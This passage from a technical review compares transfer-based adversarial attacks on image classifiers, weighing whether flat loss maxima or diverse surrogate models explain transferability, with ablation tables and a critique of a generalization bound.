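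Late-started RAP also beat variance tuning. Averaged over the 12 pairs, the targeted success rate was 22.9% for the same baseline, 31.4% with variance tuning and 37.9% with RAP. The gap between the two methods was much smaller in untargeted attacks (93.3% with variance tuning against 95.4% with RAP). A cleaner test would compare the reverse perturbation with random noise of the same size, using the same number of gradients for both.

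Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, combined the two approaches. Their attack draws 20 random neighbours per step and shifts each one slightly towards lower loss, reusing gradients from earlier steps to avoid extra computation. It then maximizes

(mean loss of the neighbours) − λ · (standard deviation of their losses)

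They prove that RAP is the special case of their method with one neighbour and equal radii for the random draw and the shift. They also report that their method transfers better than the best earlier method with half the computation.

It is unclear how much the explicit flatness term contributes. Its weight λ is the step size divided by the number of steps, or about 0.0006. The standard deviation term changes the weight of each neighbour's gradient by λ times that neighbour's standardized loss, which is less than 0.3% with 20 neighbours. Taken literally, these settings mean the attack almost purely maximizes the average loss around the image, much like averaging over noisy copies.

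### Deceptive flatness

An attack can also land on a plateau that is too small to help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, call this deceptive flatness: the loss is flat close to the example but drops sharply a little further away. (They are a different group from Zhang, Yao and Wang, who wrote *Bag of Tricks*.)

They distinguish two measures:

- Zeroth-order flatness looks at the largest drop in loss within a radius ξ of the example. RAP tries to keep this drop small.
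- First-order flatness looks at the largest gradient within that radius, multiplied by ξ. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) introduced an attack of this type, which penalizes the size of the gradient at random neighbours.

Zhang and colleagues argue that RAP gets stuck when its radius or steps are too small, and that the gradient penalty can favor a small plateau as if it were a good maximum. To see the second problem in one dimension, suppose the loss is 9 within one level of x and 2 everywhere else. The gradient and curvature at x are both zero, so the second-order formula predicts no drop under smoothing. But a target model whose loss curve is shifted by two levels has a loss of 2 at x, and the true smoothed loss for σ = 2 is about 4.7.

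Smoothing still works here even though the expansion fails, because noise as wide as the likely shift between networks reaches the cliff and lowers the plateau's score. Deceptive flatness is therefore a reason to distrust flatness measured very close to the example and to use fairly large noise.

An exact first-order measure of flatness would register any cliff inside a ball of L2 radius ξ, because the loss can't drop from its value at the center by more than ξ times the largest gradient norm in the ball. An attack misses the cliff when the ball is too small or when its few random samples happen to avoid the steep part.

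Zhang and colleagues use a weighted sum of the two measures and sample neighbours in a more varied way. They report flatter regions and higher success rates than six other attacks. Both changes affect more than flatness, so this correlation doesn't show that flatness caused the transfer. They also plot results for seven target models, and attacks succeeded more often on targets where the attacker's loss was lower. That is close to true by definition, and the plot doesn't measure the surrogate's loss around the example.

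### A bound with two terms

Attacks that seek flatness don't always transfer best. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* compares 20 attacks on the same five surrogate architectures, with a budget of 4/255 and 31 targets. RAP's success rate averaged 25.4%, only 3.2 points above I-FGSM. Five other flatness-seeking attacks reached between 28.2% and 34.5%. Input diversity reached 30.0%, and SIA, which transforms different regions of the image separately, reached 45.1% without a flatness term. RAP's poor result may partly reflect its tuning, since Qin and colleagues developed it at a budget four times as large.

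The same paper offers a theory that includes both flatness and the choice of surrogates. Its risk R is the average failure of one adversarial example over a distribution of models, on a scale from 0 to 1. In simplified form, the bound is

R(targets) ≤ worst R(surrogates) within radius ρ + D/c₁ + c₂r + sampling term

The first term is the example's failure on the surrogates plus a sharpness penalty, which is how much that failure grows at the worst nearby point. D measures how differently surrogates and targets respond to examples that fool the surrogates. The constants c₁ and c₂ trade off against each other, and r is an upper bound on the example's average failure over the surrogate distribution.

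The bound assumes that the attacker draws K surrogates independently from one distribution, but it allows the targets to come from another. It also assumes that a single parameter space can represent all the architectures. The bound can therefore apply to a ResNet surrogate and a transformer target. Standard generalization theory does not cover this case because it requires training and test cases from the same distribution.

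The bound is very weak as a numerical guarantee, however. The sampling term grows with the number of pixel values d and shrinks only with the square root of K. With d = 150,528, K = 200 and a radius ρ equal to the bound's perturbation limit γ, the term is about 11, although R can't exceed 1. Bringing it below 1 would take more than 26,000 surrogates. The attacker also can't calculate D, because the targets are unknown. The 200 surrogates in the experiments are snapshots from five training runs, so they aren't independent. The bound is useful as a list of factors that might matter, but it can't show how much each factor matters.

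### Removing flatness, and removing related surrogates

The paper's own attack, DRAP, makes it possible to measure both parts. It fine-tunes two ordinary convolutional networks, one ordinary transformer, one adversarially trained convolutional network and one adversarially trained transformer, and saves 40 versions of each. Each step uses a different version and calculates a reverse perturbation for that version alone. The inner search changes each pixel by at most 0.5/255, a much smaller limit than RAP's.

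One experiment dropped the flatness term. Another removed all surrogates of one family and tested the attack on targets from that family:

| Targets | Full attack | No flatness term | No surrogates from the same family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional networks | 80.3% | 77.7% | 47.8% |
| Ordinary transformers | 42.6% | 36.3% | 35.2% |
| Adversarially trained convolutional networks | 24.9% | 24.1% | 23.7% |
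| Adversarially trained transformers | 20.2% | 20.0% | 16.6% |

For ordinary convolutional targets, removing the related surrogates caused a 32.5-point drop, while removing the flatness term caused a drop of about 2.6 points. The two drops were similar for ordinary transformers, where flatness seems to matter most. Removing a family of surrogates probably also shortened the attack, because DRAP takes one step per saved network. But removing only half of a family made little difference, so the number of steps is unlikely to explain the large drop.

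Flatness helped less when the attack already transformed the image at random. Averaged over all targets, dropping the flatness term lowered the success rate by 2.5 points for DRAP alone and 2.2 with blurred gradients, but by only 1.1 with random resizing or with Admix, which mixes in parts of other images. Random transformations may therefore supply some of the same benefit as the search for flat regions. Without its flatness term, DRAP still averaged 43.6%, nearly twice the 22.2% of I-FGSM on the five original networks, because of momentum and the 200 saved networks.

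The framework classifies random transformations and changes to the surrogate's weights as ways to diversify the surrogate, not to find flatter maxima. On this view, randomly resizing an image gives the attacker the gradient of a slightly different model, and attacking many such models makes the example more likely to fool a new one.

### The analogy with training

This reading treats making an adversarial example like training a network:

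| Training a network | Making a transfer attack |
|---|---|
| Weights to adjust | Pixel changes to adjust |
| Training images | Surrogates |
| Randomly altered training images | Random transformations of the input or the surrogate |
| New images at test time | Target models |
| Overfitting to the training images | Surrogate overfitting |

The analogy, which Zhang and colleagues trace to earlier work by Lin and others and by Wang and He, also inspired the flatness hypothesis. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* starts from the finding that networks at flat minima of the training loss often do better on new images, and assumes that adversarial examples at flat maxima likewise transfer better. The two explanations therefore overlap, but under the flatness hypothesis the attack needs a better kind of maximum on the surrogate it has, while under the other it needs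 more, and more varied, surrogates.

If only variety mattered, a deterministic search on one fixed surrogate should gain little. RAP's gains are evidence against this, although they nearly vanished for plain I-FGSM from VGG-16. If only flatness mattered, replacing related surrogates with unrelated ones should not reduce transfer as long as the example stays equally flat. The removal experiment suggests that it does, but the paper doesn't control for flatness.

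The analogy also predicts that near-duplicate surrogates add little, as repeated training images do. This fits the small effect of removing half of a family, about which the flatness hypothesis makes no prediction.

One could test this directly by making two sets of examples on the same surrogate, one with random resizing and one with RAP, and comparing pairs with the same surrogate loss and the same smoothed loss. If random resizing improves transfer only by finding flatter maxima, the paired examples should transfer equally well. If the randomly resized examples transfer better, the resizing must also help in another way, such as by simulating other models. The result could depend on the noise level used to measure flatness, so the test should cover several, from a fraction of a pixel level up to the full perturbation budget.
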